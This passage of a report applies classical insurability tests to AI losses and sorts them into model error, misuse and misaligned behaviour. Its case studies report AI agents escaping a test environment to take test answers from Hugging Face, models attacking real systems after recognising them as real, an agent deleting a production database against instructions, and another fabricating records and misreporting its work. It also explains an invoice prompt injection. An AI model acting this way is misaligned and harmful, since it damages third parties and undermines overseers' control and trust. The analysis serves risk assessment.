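# Whether AI accidents, misuse and misalignment can be insured: the classical tests applied

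## What makes a loss insurable

In insurance, many people or firms each pay a modest sum in advance so that the few who suffer a loss are compensated. A risk is insurable to the extent that private insurers can cover it at a price buyers will pay. Insurers and actuaries (the specialists who estimate how often losses occur and what they cost) judge a new risk by a few conditions that follow from how insurers make money. They look for a chance of loss that can be calculated, losses that strike policyholders independently of one another, a limit on the largest loss, policyholders who keep trying to prevent losses, and a premium that buyers can afford. They now have to apply the same conditions to losses from artificial intelligence, whether caused by a system's error, a person who uses the system to do harm, or a system that pursues a goal nobody wanted.

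### How insurance works

People shared losses long before there were insurance companies. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) cites a Talmudic account of donkey drivers who travelled in caravan and insured one another. The modern marine insurance market grew up around Lloyd's Coffee House in London. Individual underwriters could meet there from 1688, according to *Paying the Price* (1998), a study of disaster insurance in the United States. Insurance still works on the same principle. *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* (Hammond and Shapiro, 1986) describes its simplest form as a way to move the cost of losses from the victims to the whole insured group, so that each member pays the average cost.

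Suppose an insurer sells one-year policies to 1,000 firms that each run an AI system, and each firm has a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim during the year. The expected loss per policy is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. Across all the policies, the insurer expects 20 claims totaling $10 million. This simplified example is enough to illustrate what each condition for insurability does.

A single firm cannot rely on the average loss of $10,000, because it loses nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $500,000 in each of the other two. Ten firms that pooled their losses would do only a little better. In about 82% of years none of them would have a claim, and in a year with one claim each would owe $50,000, five times the expected cost. With 1,000 firms, the chance of a year without a claim is under two in a billion, and in most years each firm would owe within a few thousand dollars of $10,000. This is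 the law of large numbers, by which the average loss of many independent risks settles near its expected value as their number grows. Berliner calls this an apparent paradox, because an insurer takes on other people's uncertainties and usually becomes more stable the more of them it accepts.

The premium, the price of the policy, has to cover more than the expected loss. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides it into a pure risk premium equal to expected losses, safety loadings, and a loading for the insurer's expenses. One safety loading covers the chance that claims in a given year exceed the average, and another covers the chance that the insurer has estimated the average wrongly. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) puts transaction costs at up to 30% of the premium in lines such as car insurance. At 30%, a policy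 in the portfolio would cost about $14,300 before any safety loading.

Most policies also leave part of the loss with the buyer. The policyholder pays the first part of each loss, up to an amount called the deductible, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000, the insurer in the example would pay $450,000 per claim, and its expected cost would fall to $9,000 per policy. A limit of $250,000 with no deductible would halve the expected cost to $5,000, and a firm with a claim would pay the other $250,000 itself.

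Economic theory favours deductibles. Gollier explains that the amount a cautious buyer will pay to insure against a loss rises roughly with the square of its size, while the cost of running the insurance rises only in proportion, so buyers should bear small losses themselves and insure against large ones. Real markets often show the opposite pattern. For example, a driver can easily insure against a cracked windscreen, but a homeowner may struggle to insure against an earthquake. Gollier concludes that transaction costs do not explain why insurers shun large risks.

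Insurers can buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. McIsaac and Babbel explain in *The World Bank Primer on Reinsurance* that it spreads the industry's losses among a group of companies so that no single one carries too much. The insurer of the 1,000 firms might, for example, keep the first $15 million of a year's claims and pay a reinsurer to take the next $20 million. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser stress that reinsurance lets an insurer offload risk that has become too concentrated. Berliner adds that it allows small insurers to compete with large ones even for big risks. He also notes that the spreading stops when another transfer would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth.

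Policies also differ in whose loss they pay for. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss. Liability, or third-party, cover pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else, and usually the cost of defending the case. The cyber policies that Biener and colleagues survey contain both. Their first-party sections cover profit lost during a hack, data restoration and extortion payments, and their third-party sections cover legal claims after confidential information leaks.

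Liability losses also depend on the courts. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) explain in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, that a claimant against the provider of a generative AI product must typically show that someone outside the company suffered actual harm, that the provider breached a duty of care or a contract, and that the breach was the proximate cause of the harm. Many software providers also limit what they owe through their terms of service. The same faulty output can therefore cost a business a great deal and leave nobody liable for it. Lior (2022) argues in *Insuring AI* that without liability rules, businesses have no reason to buy liability insurance. Whether the $500,000 is the firm's own loss or damages it owes to a customer matters a good deal when estimating the 2%, though it does not change the arithmetic of the portfolio.

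### Berliner's nine criteria

Baruch Berliner, who worked at the Swiss Reinsurance Company in Zurich, published the best-known list of conditions in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Later authors sort its nine criteria into three groups. Actuarial criteria concern the losses themselves, market criteria the bargain between insurer and buyer, and societal criteria what the law and public morals allow. The table lists the criteria in Biener and colleagues' wording, slightly shortened, with the test each one contributes to.

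| Group | Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss occurrence | Losses are independent and predictable | Calculable chance; independence |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Limited largest loss |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate | Affordable premium |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | Large | Calculable chance |
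| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Little moral hazard |
| Market | Insurance premium | Recovers costs and is affordable | Affordable premium |
| Market | Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Limited largest loss; affordable premium |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Little moral hazard |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Little moral hazard; calculable chance |

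Authors who cite Berliner do not all use the same list of criteria. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, a study of insurance for people on low incomes, say that they changed it. They replaced Berliner's fourth criterion, that losses happen often, with a large pool of policyholders, arguing that frequent losses are hard to insure because the cost of handling each claim uses up the benefit. Berliner also wanted the premium to give a sufficient return on the insurer's capital, while they ask only that it cover all relevant costs, including the cost of capital. Their version has since become common, and the 2015 cyber study repeats its main requirements.

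Hammond and Shapiro, writing closer to the original, discuss the average loss together with the average time between two losses, and argue that small, frequent losses are more insurable because they are more predictable. They combine public policy with legal restrictions and discuss moral hazard under its own heading. Gollier condenses the criteria further. In his summary of the actuarial view, a risk is insurable if the law of large numbers applies, which implies that the largest loss is not enormous, losses are not too closely correlated, the probability of loss is not too low, the legal environment is stable, and the distribution of losses can be estimated objectively. More recently, Jia and colleagues applied Berliner's framework to generative AI.

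### The five tests

Five tests carry most of the weight of the nine criteria, and each guards an insurer against a different way of losing money.

An insurer must be able to calculate the chance of loss to set a premium that is right on average. If the true chance in the portfolio is 3% instead of 2%, expected claims are $15 million, and an insurer that collects $10,000 a policy to pay them is $5 million short in an ordinary year. Selling another 1,000 policies doubles the shortfall, because a larger pool reduces the effect of bad luck but does not correct a bad estimate. Berliner's criterion of loss exposure is also relevant, since an insurer with few policies sees few claims from which to estimate the chance of loss.

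An insurer needs losses to be independent so that it is unlikely that all its policyholders will claim in the same year. If one fault reached every AI system in the portfolio, the insurer would owe $500 million in a year for which it had collected perhaps $14 million. An event that causes claims under many policies together is called a common shock. It can bankrupt the insurer without changing the long-run average loss, because the law of large numbers holds only for losses that occur independently.

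An insurer needs to know that it could survive paying the maximum possible loss, which is the largest loss that one event could cause. A policy limit caps only the loss on that policy, so 1,000 policies capped at $500,000 each could still cost the insurer $500 million in total. Hammond and Shapiro faced this problem in 1986, when life and health insurers were trying to assess the risk from AIDS. The largest loss for one patient was as easy to estimate as for any other disease, and in some ways easier because most patients died within five years, but nobody could estimate how many patients there would be. As Hammond and Shapiro expected, insurers responded with caution.

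Moral hazard is the insured's weaker incentive to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. A firm with full cover may stop paying staff to check what its AI system sends to customers, raising the chance of a loss from the 2% on which the insurer based its premium to 4%. The test protects the insurer from raising the risk by insuring it.

Adverse selection is a related problem that also arises because buyers know things the insurer does not. Riskier buyers tend to seek more cover, and insurers cannot fully detect the extra risk and charge for it. If half the 1,000 firms have a 1% chance of a claim, half have a 3% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges everyone the average, $10,000. That is twice the careful firms' expected loss. If they leave, the remaining 500 firms pay $5 million in premiums and have $7.5 million in expected claims. The insurer must then raise its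 price, which drives out the least risky of the remaining buyers. Gollier notes that, in the extreme case, insurers set a rate that breaks even only on the high-risk buyers.

To pass the test of an affordable premium, a policy must be priced so that enough firms will buy it to form a pool. At a 2% chance of loss, $14,300 buys $500,000 of cover, and many firms would pay it. At a 20% chance, the same cover would cost about $143,000 a year on the same expense ratio, and a firm might do as well to save the money instead. An insurer can always lower the premium by covering less, but taken far enough this leaves the policy nearly worthless. Biener and colleagues describe something close to this in cyber insurance, where uncertainty about average losses led insurers to set high deductibles and low maximum cover, leaving policies of little value to the managers who might have bought them.

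This report does not test the two societal criteria separately. It considers them where a policy might reward wrongdoing, which is why the table groups them with moral hazard, and where a change in the law could invalidate an estimate of claims costs.

### A matter of degree

Berliner's criteria have no numerical thresholds. They use terms such as "moderate", "manageable", "acceptable" and "not excessive", and don't specify how much strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. An underwriter can use them as a checklist to identify what makes a risk hard to insure, but cannot derive from them whether a market will exist.

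Gollier gives counterexamples to the classical tests. Lloyd's insured against someone capturing the Loch Ness monster, and ordinary insurers covered the failure of Ariane V, a new European satellite launcher for which there were no data. Yet nobody sells cover against divorce or a missed promotion, although both are common enough that the law of large numbers could apply. He therefore prefers an economic definition, under which a risk is uninsurable when no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller, and partly uninsurable when they can achieve only some of the transfers that would. On this view, the buyer's fear of loss matters as much as the characteristics of the risk. A high maximum loss can therefore make a risk either harder or easier to insure, because it worries both the insurer and the customer.

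The objection holds for a one-off like the Loch Ness policy, which an underwriter could afford to get wrong. But the actuarial conditions still apply to an insurer that wants to sell thousands of similar policies year after year.

Insurers cover many risks between these extremes on restricted terms. Hammond and Shapiro mention earthquake and war, for which rates are high and amounts limited. They also thought that an insurer in 1986 could probably have written life cover for a randomly selected AIDS patient for a short period, but not for a long one. Cyber risk is a more recent case. Biener and colleagues tested 994 cyber losses against the nine criteria and found serious problems with correlated losses, scarce data and information asymmetry. Even so, American insurers were then collecting about $1.3 billion a year in cyber premiums, and the total was growing by 10% to 25% a year.

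The boundary of insurability also differs between companies and moves over time. Berliner observes that an insurer sets its own limits when it sets its business policy, and that a company that chooses and reinsures its risks well frees capacity for risks it would once have refused. Berliner and Bühlmann (1986) discuss the same idea in *Subjective determination of limits of insurability on the grounds of strategic planning*.

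### Fortuity and the burglar

Fortuity is the requirement that a loss be accidental from the standpoint of the insured. It causes more confusion than the other requirements when the harm is deliberate. Hammond and Shapiro treat it as part of randomness, by which they mean that losses are accidental and beyond the insured's control.

Whether a loss is accidental depends on the standpoint of the insured. A burglar plans the theft, but the householder does not choose it, cannot foresee when it will happen, and would prevent it if he could. To him it is as much an accident as a burst pipe, and insurers readily cover it. If the householder hires the burglar, the loss is no longer fortuitous, because the person who would collect the money decided that it should happen. Similarly, an insurer can cover a house against arson by a stranger, while arson by the owner is Hammond and Shapiro's example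 of extreme moral hazard.

Harm can therefore be insurable even when someone causes it deliberately, and cyber policies depend on this. The first-party sections that Biener and colleagues list include hacking, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and all hostile attacks on the firm's information and technology.

Control over a loss is also usually a matter of degree. A householder cannot decide whether a burglar comes, but he can make a burglary easier by leaving a window open. Hammond and Shapiro concede that insureds seldom lack control entirely, and say that the more control the insured has over the probability of loss, the more likely the risk is to be uninsurable. A clause that requires working locks, or a deductible that makes the householder pay the first few hundred dollars of a loss, restores some of his incentive to prevent it.

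Burglary passes the other tests for reasons that have little to do with fortuity. Thieves mostly work separately, a single burglary cannot take more than the house contains, and there have been enough past burglaries to estimate how often they happen. If a thief found a way to open every lock of one popular make, each loss would still be an accident to the householder, but the losses would no longer be independent, and the insurer would receive all the claims in the same week.

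## Sorting a loss by its cause

The cause of a loss is harder to establish with an AI system than with a burglary, because the same damage can come from a mistake (accident), a criminal (misuse), or a system working towards something its owners did not want (misalignment). An insurer has to decide which it was before applying the five tests, since the results differ for the three kinds of loss.

The 2% in the portfolio of 1,000 firms is a sum of three chances. Suppose, for illustration, that model error contributes 1.4 percentage points, misuse 0.5 and misaligned behaviour 0.1. In an average year the insurer pays 14 claims for errors, five for misuse and one for misaligned behaviour. If a claims adjuster (the person who investigates a claim) files one of the misuse claims under misaligned behaviour by mistake, the year's total payout stays the same. But the recorded rate of misuse falls by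 a fifth, the recorded rate of misaligned behaviour doubles, and the insurer bases next year's terms on the wrong figures.

Osborne's University of Oxford slides, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, divide the insurable risks in much the same way, into capabilities failure (performance shortfalls), alignment failure (goal misalignment) and misuse (malicious exploitation). These descriptions are brief, and an adjuster needs something closer to a procedure to sort a claim by its cause.

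### Four questions for the adjuster

Four questions, asked in order, will sort most AI losses:

1. Did a person intend the harm? If so, the loss is misuse.
2. Was that person the insured? If so, the loss is not fortuitous.
3. If nobody intended the harm, did the system work towards an end that its developer and operator did not want, or did it fail at the end they did want? An unwanted end makes the loss misaligned behaviour, and a failure at the wanted end makes it model error.
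4. Who bears the loss: the developer, the deploying firm, the user or a third party?

A person can intend an act without intending the harm it causes. An engineer who tells a model to break into a mock network intends the attack but does not want to harm any real company. If the model then breaks into a real company's network, nobody intended the harm.

To answer the question about ends, an adjuster compares what the system's actions were directed at with what its operator asked for. The adjuster doesn't need to decide whether the system has wishes. A navigation system that picks a slow road because its map is out of date has worked towards the driver's end and failed. One that steers cars past a particular shop, because doing so happened to raise its score in training, has worked towards a different end, even if every driver arrives.

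The parties in the last question follow Osborne's list of who is insurable. The developer trains the model, the deploying firm uses it in a product or business, the user gives it tasks or relies on its answers, and a third party is anyone else the model harms. One company can fill two of these roles. A loss can also move from one party to another when the party that suffers it recovers compensation from someone who is legally liable.

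### A chatbot's mistake and a deepfake fraud

The easiest case to sort is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided on 14 February 2024. Before booking, a passenger asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the reduction after purchase, but the airline's policy required them to apply in advance. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fare, or 812.02 dollars with interest and fees (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*).

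The loss was a model error, because nobody meant to mislead the passenger and the chatbot was doing the job the airline gave it, badly. The loss fell first on the user, then on the deploying firm, because the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline could in principle have claimed on a liability policy, but with the $50,000 deductible from the earlier example, it would have received nothing.

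Model errors can also be expensive. AI Central's *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article on insurers and AI, describes a claim against Google for more than $110 million by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The company says the AI-written summaries in Google's search results included a made-up lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled. If so, the claim belongs in the same class as the airline's, but here Google both developed and deployed the system, and the company that lost the sales was a third party that could be harmed without ever using it.

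Arup, a British engineering firm, lost £20 million in a fraud in early 2024. According to AI Central, its employees approved a transfer during a video call in which deepfakes, or synthetic video and voices, imitated their colleagues. Criminals with no connection to Arup intended the harm, so the loss is misuse and, from Arup's standpoint, an accident. Arup bore the loss directly, so it would naturally claim on first-party crime or cyber cover.

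Thieves planned the Arup fraud, employees approved the payment, and only the thieves used AI. AI Central is therefore wrong to group it with the Air Canada and Wolf River cases as one in which a company's AI created liability with "no human decision in the causal chain". Leung and colleagues use a more helpful test, which is whether the insured's own AI system took in the malicious input and acted on it. If a deepfake caller deceives a human employee, they treat the loss as an outside attack, which other kinds of policy may cover, but if the caller deceives the firm's AI customer service agent, the firm's own system is part of the cause.

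### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose model the agents ran on, but supposed that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an openly available one. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. An adjuster classifying the loss that day would have called it misuse.

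That answer no longer held five days later, when OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be closed to the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and took them from Hugging Face's production database.

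So the adjuster would have had to sort the loss again. OpenAI wanted the models to attack practice targets, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone there wanted them to attack Hugging Face. It later wrote that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The models did not fail at the task through incompetence, either. They tried to get the answers instead of solving the problems, and did so by attacking a company that had no part in the test. The loss counts as misaligned behaviour because the models pursued an end that neither the developer nor the operator wanted (OpenAI was both).

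OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August came close to the same view, concluding that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The definition does not require malice. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

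Another argument is that the real cause was human carelessness. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. If a court agrees, OpenAI is more likely to have to pay. But carelessness doesn't change the class of the loss, just as leaving a gate open doesn't turn a dog bite into an assault by the owner.

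The incident harmed several parties. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and pay for outside investigators, costs that a first-party cyber policy might cover. It could also seek damages from OpenAI, as could the customers whose datasets were accessed. OpenAI found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, so the holders of those accounts are possible claimants. OpenAI also suffered a loss, because the models compromised parts of its research infrastructure on their way out of its systems.

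None of these parties brought the lawsuits that followed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for $100 million in computing capacity instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued in late September under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. Its ground for suing is that it used its own staff and resources to deal with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Florida's attorney general then sued to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

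California followed with its own suit on 16 November. It wants court orders, a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. No court had ruled on the state's allegations at that date, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These plaintiffs mostly want OpenAI to change its conduct or pay a penalty, so insurers have learned little from the intrusion about what a victim's claim would cost.

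### A manipulated agent

Some losses have two causes, so sorting them requires a rule for choosing between the two. The most common example is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a document, web page or other material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and a firm's AI accounts agent obeys it. The loss is misuse because a thief intended the harm. But the system's failure also caused it, since a sound system would have treated the instruction as text on an invoice and not paid the thief.

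It is sensible to class the loss by the person who caused it and record the model's weakness beside it. Without the thief there would have been no loss that day, and for the firm the loss is still fortuitous. The weakness still matters to the insurer because every other firm using the same model may have it, and because an insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue whoever else was responsible, which here might include the model's developer. Leung and colleagues warn that this right, called subrogation, depends on the contract between the firm and its vendor, which may cap what the vendor owes.

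They also show why a firm's defences can't be judged from a single kind of failure. They score a system's controls separately against misuse by a legitimate user, misbehaviour by the model without any attacker, and manipulation from outside, and count only the lowest score. For example, a filter for hidden instructions won't stop an agent that exceeds its authority on its own.

### A badly specified task

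The reverse confusion arises when people set a task badly and the result looks like misalignment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six runs a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

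In each case Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models searched for their target and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then took and used that company's credentials. An unreleased research model broke into an application at a third company and stopped when it worked out that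 the target was real.

All three organisations could claim against Anthropic or Irregular, and perhaps so could the owners of the other machines that ran the package. But they first had to learn that they had lost something. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic judges the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about an outside review. But its account is detailed enough to check the conclusion by looking at what each model did once it had reason to think its targets were real. If a system stops when its false belief about the situation is corrected, that belief caused the loss, and the loss is a model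 error to which the people who set up the test contributed heavily. If it carries on, it is by then working towards something its operator did not want.

On that test the research model's intrusion was an error. Opus 4.7 did worse, because it recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, its written reasoning was that the real company must be part of the exercise, which could still count as a mistake. The other two look more like misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5 falls in between. It noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded from poor evidence that it was not. An insurer that had to put all six runs into one class would probably choose model error, but would lose the differences between them.

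Coding agents pose the same difficulty in ordinary businesses. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's production database and its backups. The founder said this took nine seconds, according to Leung and colleagues. The agent had run into a login problem in a test environment and deleted the data as a step toward getting past it. PocketOS wanted the problem solved but had reportedly told the agent not to touch production. When a system knowingly does something its operator has expressly forbidden, the loss fits misaligned behaviour better than error. If the agent mistook the production database for a test copy, the loss is a plain mistake, though the damage is the same.

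### The evidence needed to attribute a loss

To choose between such versions, an adjuster needs a record of the information the system had when it acted. The agent's own account is unreliable. The PocketOS agent reportedly produced a written admission that it had broken its instructions, but a language model will write a plausible explanation on request. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a freeze on changes, generated about 4,000 fictitious users, and wrongly stated that the deletion was irreversible. Leung and colleagues conclude that in such a case investigators must rely on logs, database records and backups.

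Their paper, dated 2 June 2026, proposes a method for doing this. It distinguishes reconstructing an event (what happened) from reconstructing a state (what the AI system consisted of at the time). After a loss, a firm should be able to answer five questions: what state the system was in, what inputs and context shaped its behaviour, what controls and permissions applied, what the system produced or did, and how that caused the loss. Perfect replay is unnecessary, but an outsider must be able to answer all five without relying on the firm's memory. The paper lists seven kinds of record for this purpose, which the table shows alongside the sorting questions.

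| Record | Examples | What it helps an adjuster settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and policy | The operator's standing instructions, guardrail settings | What end the operator wanted |
| Inputs and context | User requests, retrieved documents, stored memory | Whether somebody manipulated the system |
| Model and vendor | Model name, version, configuration | Whether the fault may lie with the developer |
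| Tools and identity | Tool calls, accounts, permissions | Whether the system went beyond its authority |
| Human decisions | Approvals, overrides, accepted risks | Whether the insured knew or agreed |
| Output and action | Text, transactions, database changes | What the system did |
| Loss and claim | Timeline, loss calculation, correspondence | Who lost how much |

The method then scores a firm from 0 to 3 on each of three points: whether it had enforceable limits on the system, whether it can reconstruct the loss, and whether it has insurance that covers the loss. Leung and colleagues consider the risk properly transferred to an insurer only if the firm scores at least 2 on all three. PocketOS scores 0 on the first point, because it had given the agent an instruction but nothing technical prevented the agent from breaking it. It scores 2 on the second and 1 on the third.

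The Air Canada case scores 1 on every point. The passenger kept evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but the published decision does not show that the airline produced any record of the model, its instructions or the source it drew on. The award was tiny and the class of loss is clear, but outsiders still can't tell whether the model invented the rule or repeated a badly worded page, which would matter to an insurer trying to recover the money from a supplier.

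Many firms lack the records to answer the five questions. A firm that builds on another company's foundation model keeps its own requests, the model's answers and the actions its agents took, but the vendor holds the model's internal details and the state of its safety filters. Leung and colleagues therefore want firms' contracts to require vendors to disclose the model version, retain logs and hand over records after an incident. They think a tamper-proof record of each run is enough for most claims, but that the vendor may also have to preserve the model as it was when the parties dispute the model's behaviour itself. Disputes over whether a loss came from error or misalignment will often involve the model's behaviour.

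Keeping records has drawbacks too, because logs contain personal data, which European law requires firms to minimise and eventually erase. Leung and colleagues suggest replacing names with codes and keeping only the data needed to answer the five questions, for as long as somebody could still bring a claim.

Nobody has tested the method on a body of real claims. The paper that proposes it scores three incidents from public reports, and only the Air Canada case had been before a tribunal. The paper also acknowledges that once insurers reward good records, firms will have a reason to keep only the records that make them look good, and that only outside audits or the insurer's own checks can counter this. Complete logs would show that the PocketOS agent deleted the database against instructions, but they might still leave its reason in doubt, in which case an adjuster should record the cause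 as unknown. If three of the portfolio's 20 claims remain unsorted and one of the other 17 was caused by misaligned behaviour, the year's true number of misalignment claims is between one and four.

Finding the cause of a loss can require records that the victim does not hold, as the Hugging Face intrusion shows. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, when it would have expected to need days, but still could not tell whose model was responsible. That information was in OpenAI's files. OpenAI later commissioned the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI itself traces the behaviour back to May.

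California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, and that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK points out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks. An insurer working from public information could not have counted the undisclosed incidents or sorted them by cause. Delangue has asked OpenAI to release the complete traces of its models' activity.

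## Estimating the chance of a loss

So far this report has assumed a 2% yearly chance of a claim in the portfolio of 1,000 firms. For car or fire insurance, an actuary would calculate this chance by dividing past claims by the number of policies. Insurers have few AI claims to count, and some of those concern systems that their makers have since replaced. They have to rely largely on tests, which estimate the 1.4 percentage points from model error much better than the 0.5 from misuse or the 0.1 from misaligned behaviour.

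### Sampling a system's errors

Model errors are the easiest to estimate because they are common enough to show up in a modest test. Suppose one of the firms uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about refunds. The insurer draws 1,000 questions at random from the firm's records, runs them through the chatbot, and has people who know the refund policy mark the answers. They find 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Another 1,000 questions would give a slightly different figure, so the insurer also calculates a 95% interval, which runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 19 times in 20. Testing four times as many questions would roughly halve the interval's width.

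The questions have to come from the firm's own task. A chatbot that gets 3% of refund questions wrong may do far better or worse at summarising contracts, and its score on a public benchmark is no guide to either. The questions also have to be distinct. If they are a thousand rewordings of the same ten, the chatbot will mostly get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, and the interval will be much too narrow.

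Most wrong answers cost nobody anything, so the chance of a claim also depends on how often a wrong answer leads to one. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year, about 300 answers will be wrong. For the firm to have a 1.4% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim, about one wrong answer in 21,400 must lead to one. At that ratio, the interval for the error rate gives a yearly chance of 1.0% to 2.0%, or 10 to 20 claims across 1,000 similar firms. But if one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, the chance is 3%. A test that found 30 wrong answers and no lawsuits can't distinguish between the two ratios, and a bigger test would not help much.

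The chance of a loss depends heavily on what the firm lets the system do. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, treats autonomy as one of the main factors in the price of insurance because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. The same foundation model poses a modest risk when it drafts text for a person to check, but a much greater one when it runs inside a payment system or a hospital.

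In an earlier paper, *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) attempt the whole calculation for a system that diagnoses Covid-19. They estimate the loss from each kind of mistake. A healthy person who tests positive has to stay at home, so the loss is the daily wage times the days of isolation times the share of productivity lost by working from home, which they set at 20%. At $250 a day for ten days, that would be $500. They add a second loss per patient for the uncertainty in the system's decisions that its developer cannot remove, and multiply the sum by the number of patients. That number can be large because the AI reads a scan in 0.744 minutes and a doctor takes 3.623, so a faulty system can misdiagnose almost five times as many people in the same time.

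Ge and Zhu expect the uncertainty to shrink as people learn more about AI, and want the premium to adjust with it. But for a new system, it is not safe to assume, as their model does, that the insurer knows how the uncertainty is distributed or that the training cases come from the same population as the patients.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, insures the error rate itself, so it doesn't have to estimate how many errors lead to claims. Under its aiSure cover, which dates from 2018, an AI provider promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. It bases the price on tested error rates and how much they vary. Suppose the maker of the refund chatbot promises an error rate of at most 5%. A system with a true rate of 5% would make 30 or fewer errors in 1,000 questions less than once in 300 tests, so chance variation in the test is a small part of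 the risk. The insurer should worry more that the system or the questions will change after the test.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs a system receives. If a tenth of next year's questions concern a new product, and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong, its error rate rises from 3% to 4.7%, which is outside the interval from the test. An update is more abrupt. When a vendor replaces the foundation model behind the chatbot, the 1,000 marked answers come from a system the firm no longer uses. The new model may be better on average but worse at answering questions about refunds.

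An insurer could repeat the test after every change, and Jia and colleagues suggest writing continuous monitoring into policies. Repeated testing can be expensive. If marking an answer costs $5, one test of 1,000 answers costs $5,000, more than a third of the $14,300 premium, and twelve monthly tests would cost over four times the premium. The insurer could have another AI model mark the answers, but would then need to know that model's error rate too. For a small policy, the insurer may spend less by covering only the version it tested.

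### How often somebody attacks

To estimate the chance of misuse, testers attack a system on purpose and count how often they succeed, a practice called red-teaming. The success rate is the chance of harm once somebody attacks. An insurer also needs to know how often somebody will. For one firm over one year, the calculation is:

expected claims = attempts × success rate × share of successes that lead to a claim

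If a firm faces 50 serious attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and 1% of the successes lead to a claim, it can expect 0.005 claims a year, which is the 0.5% in the portfolio.

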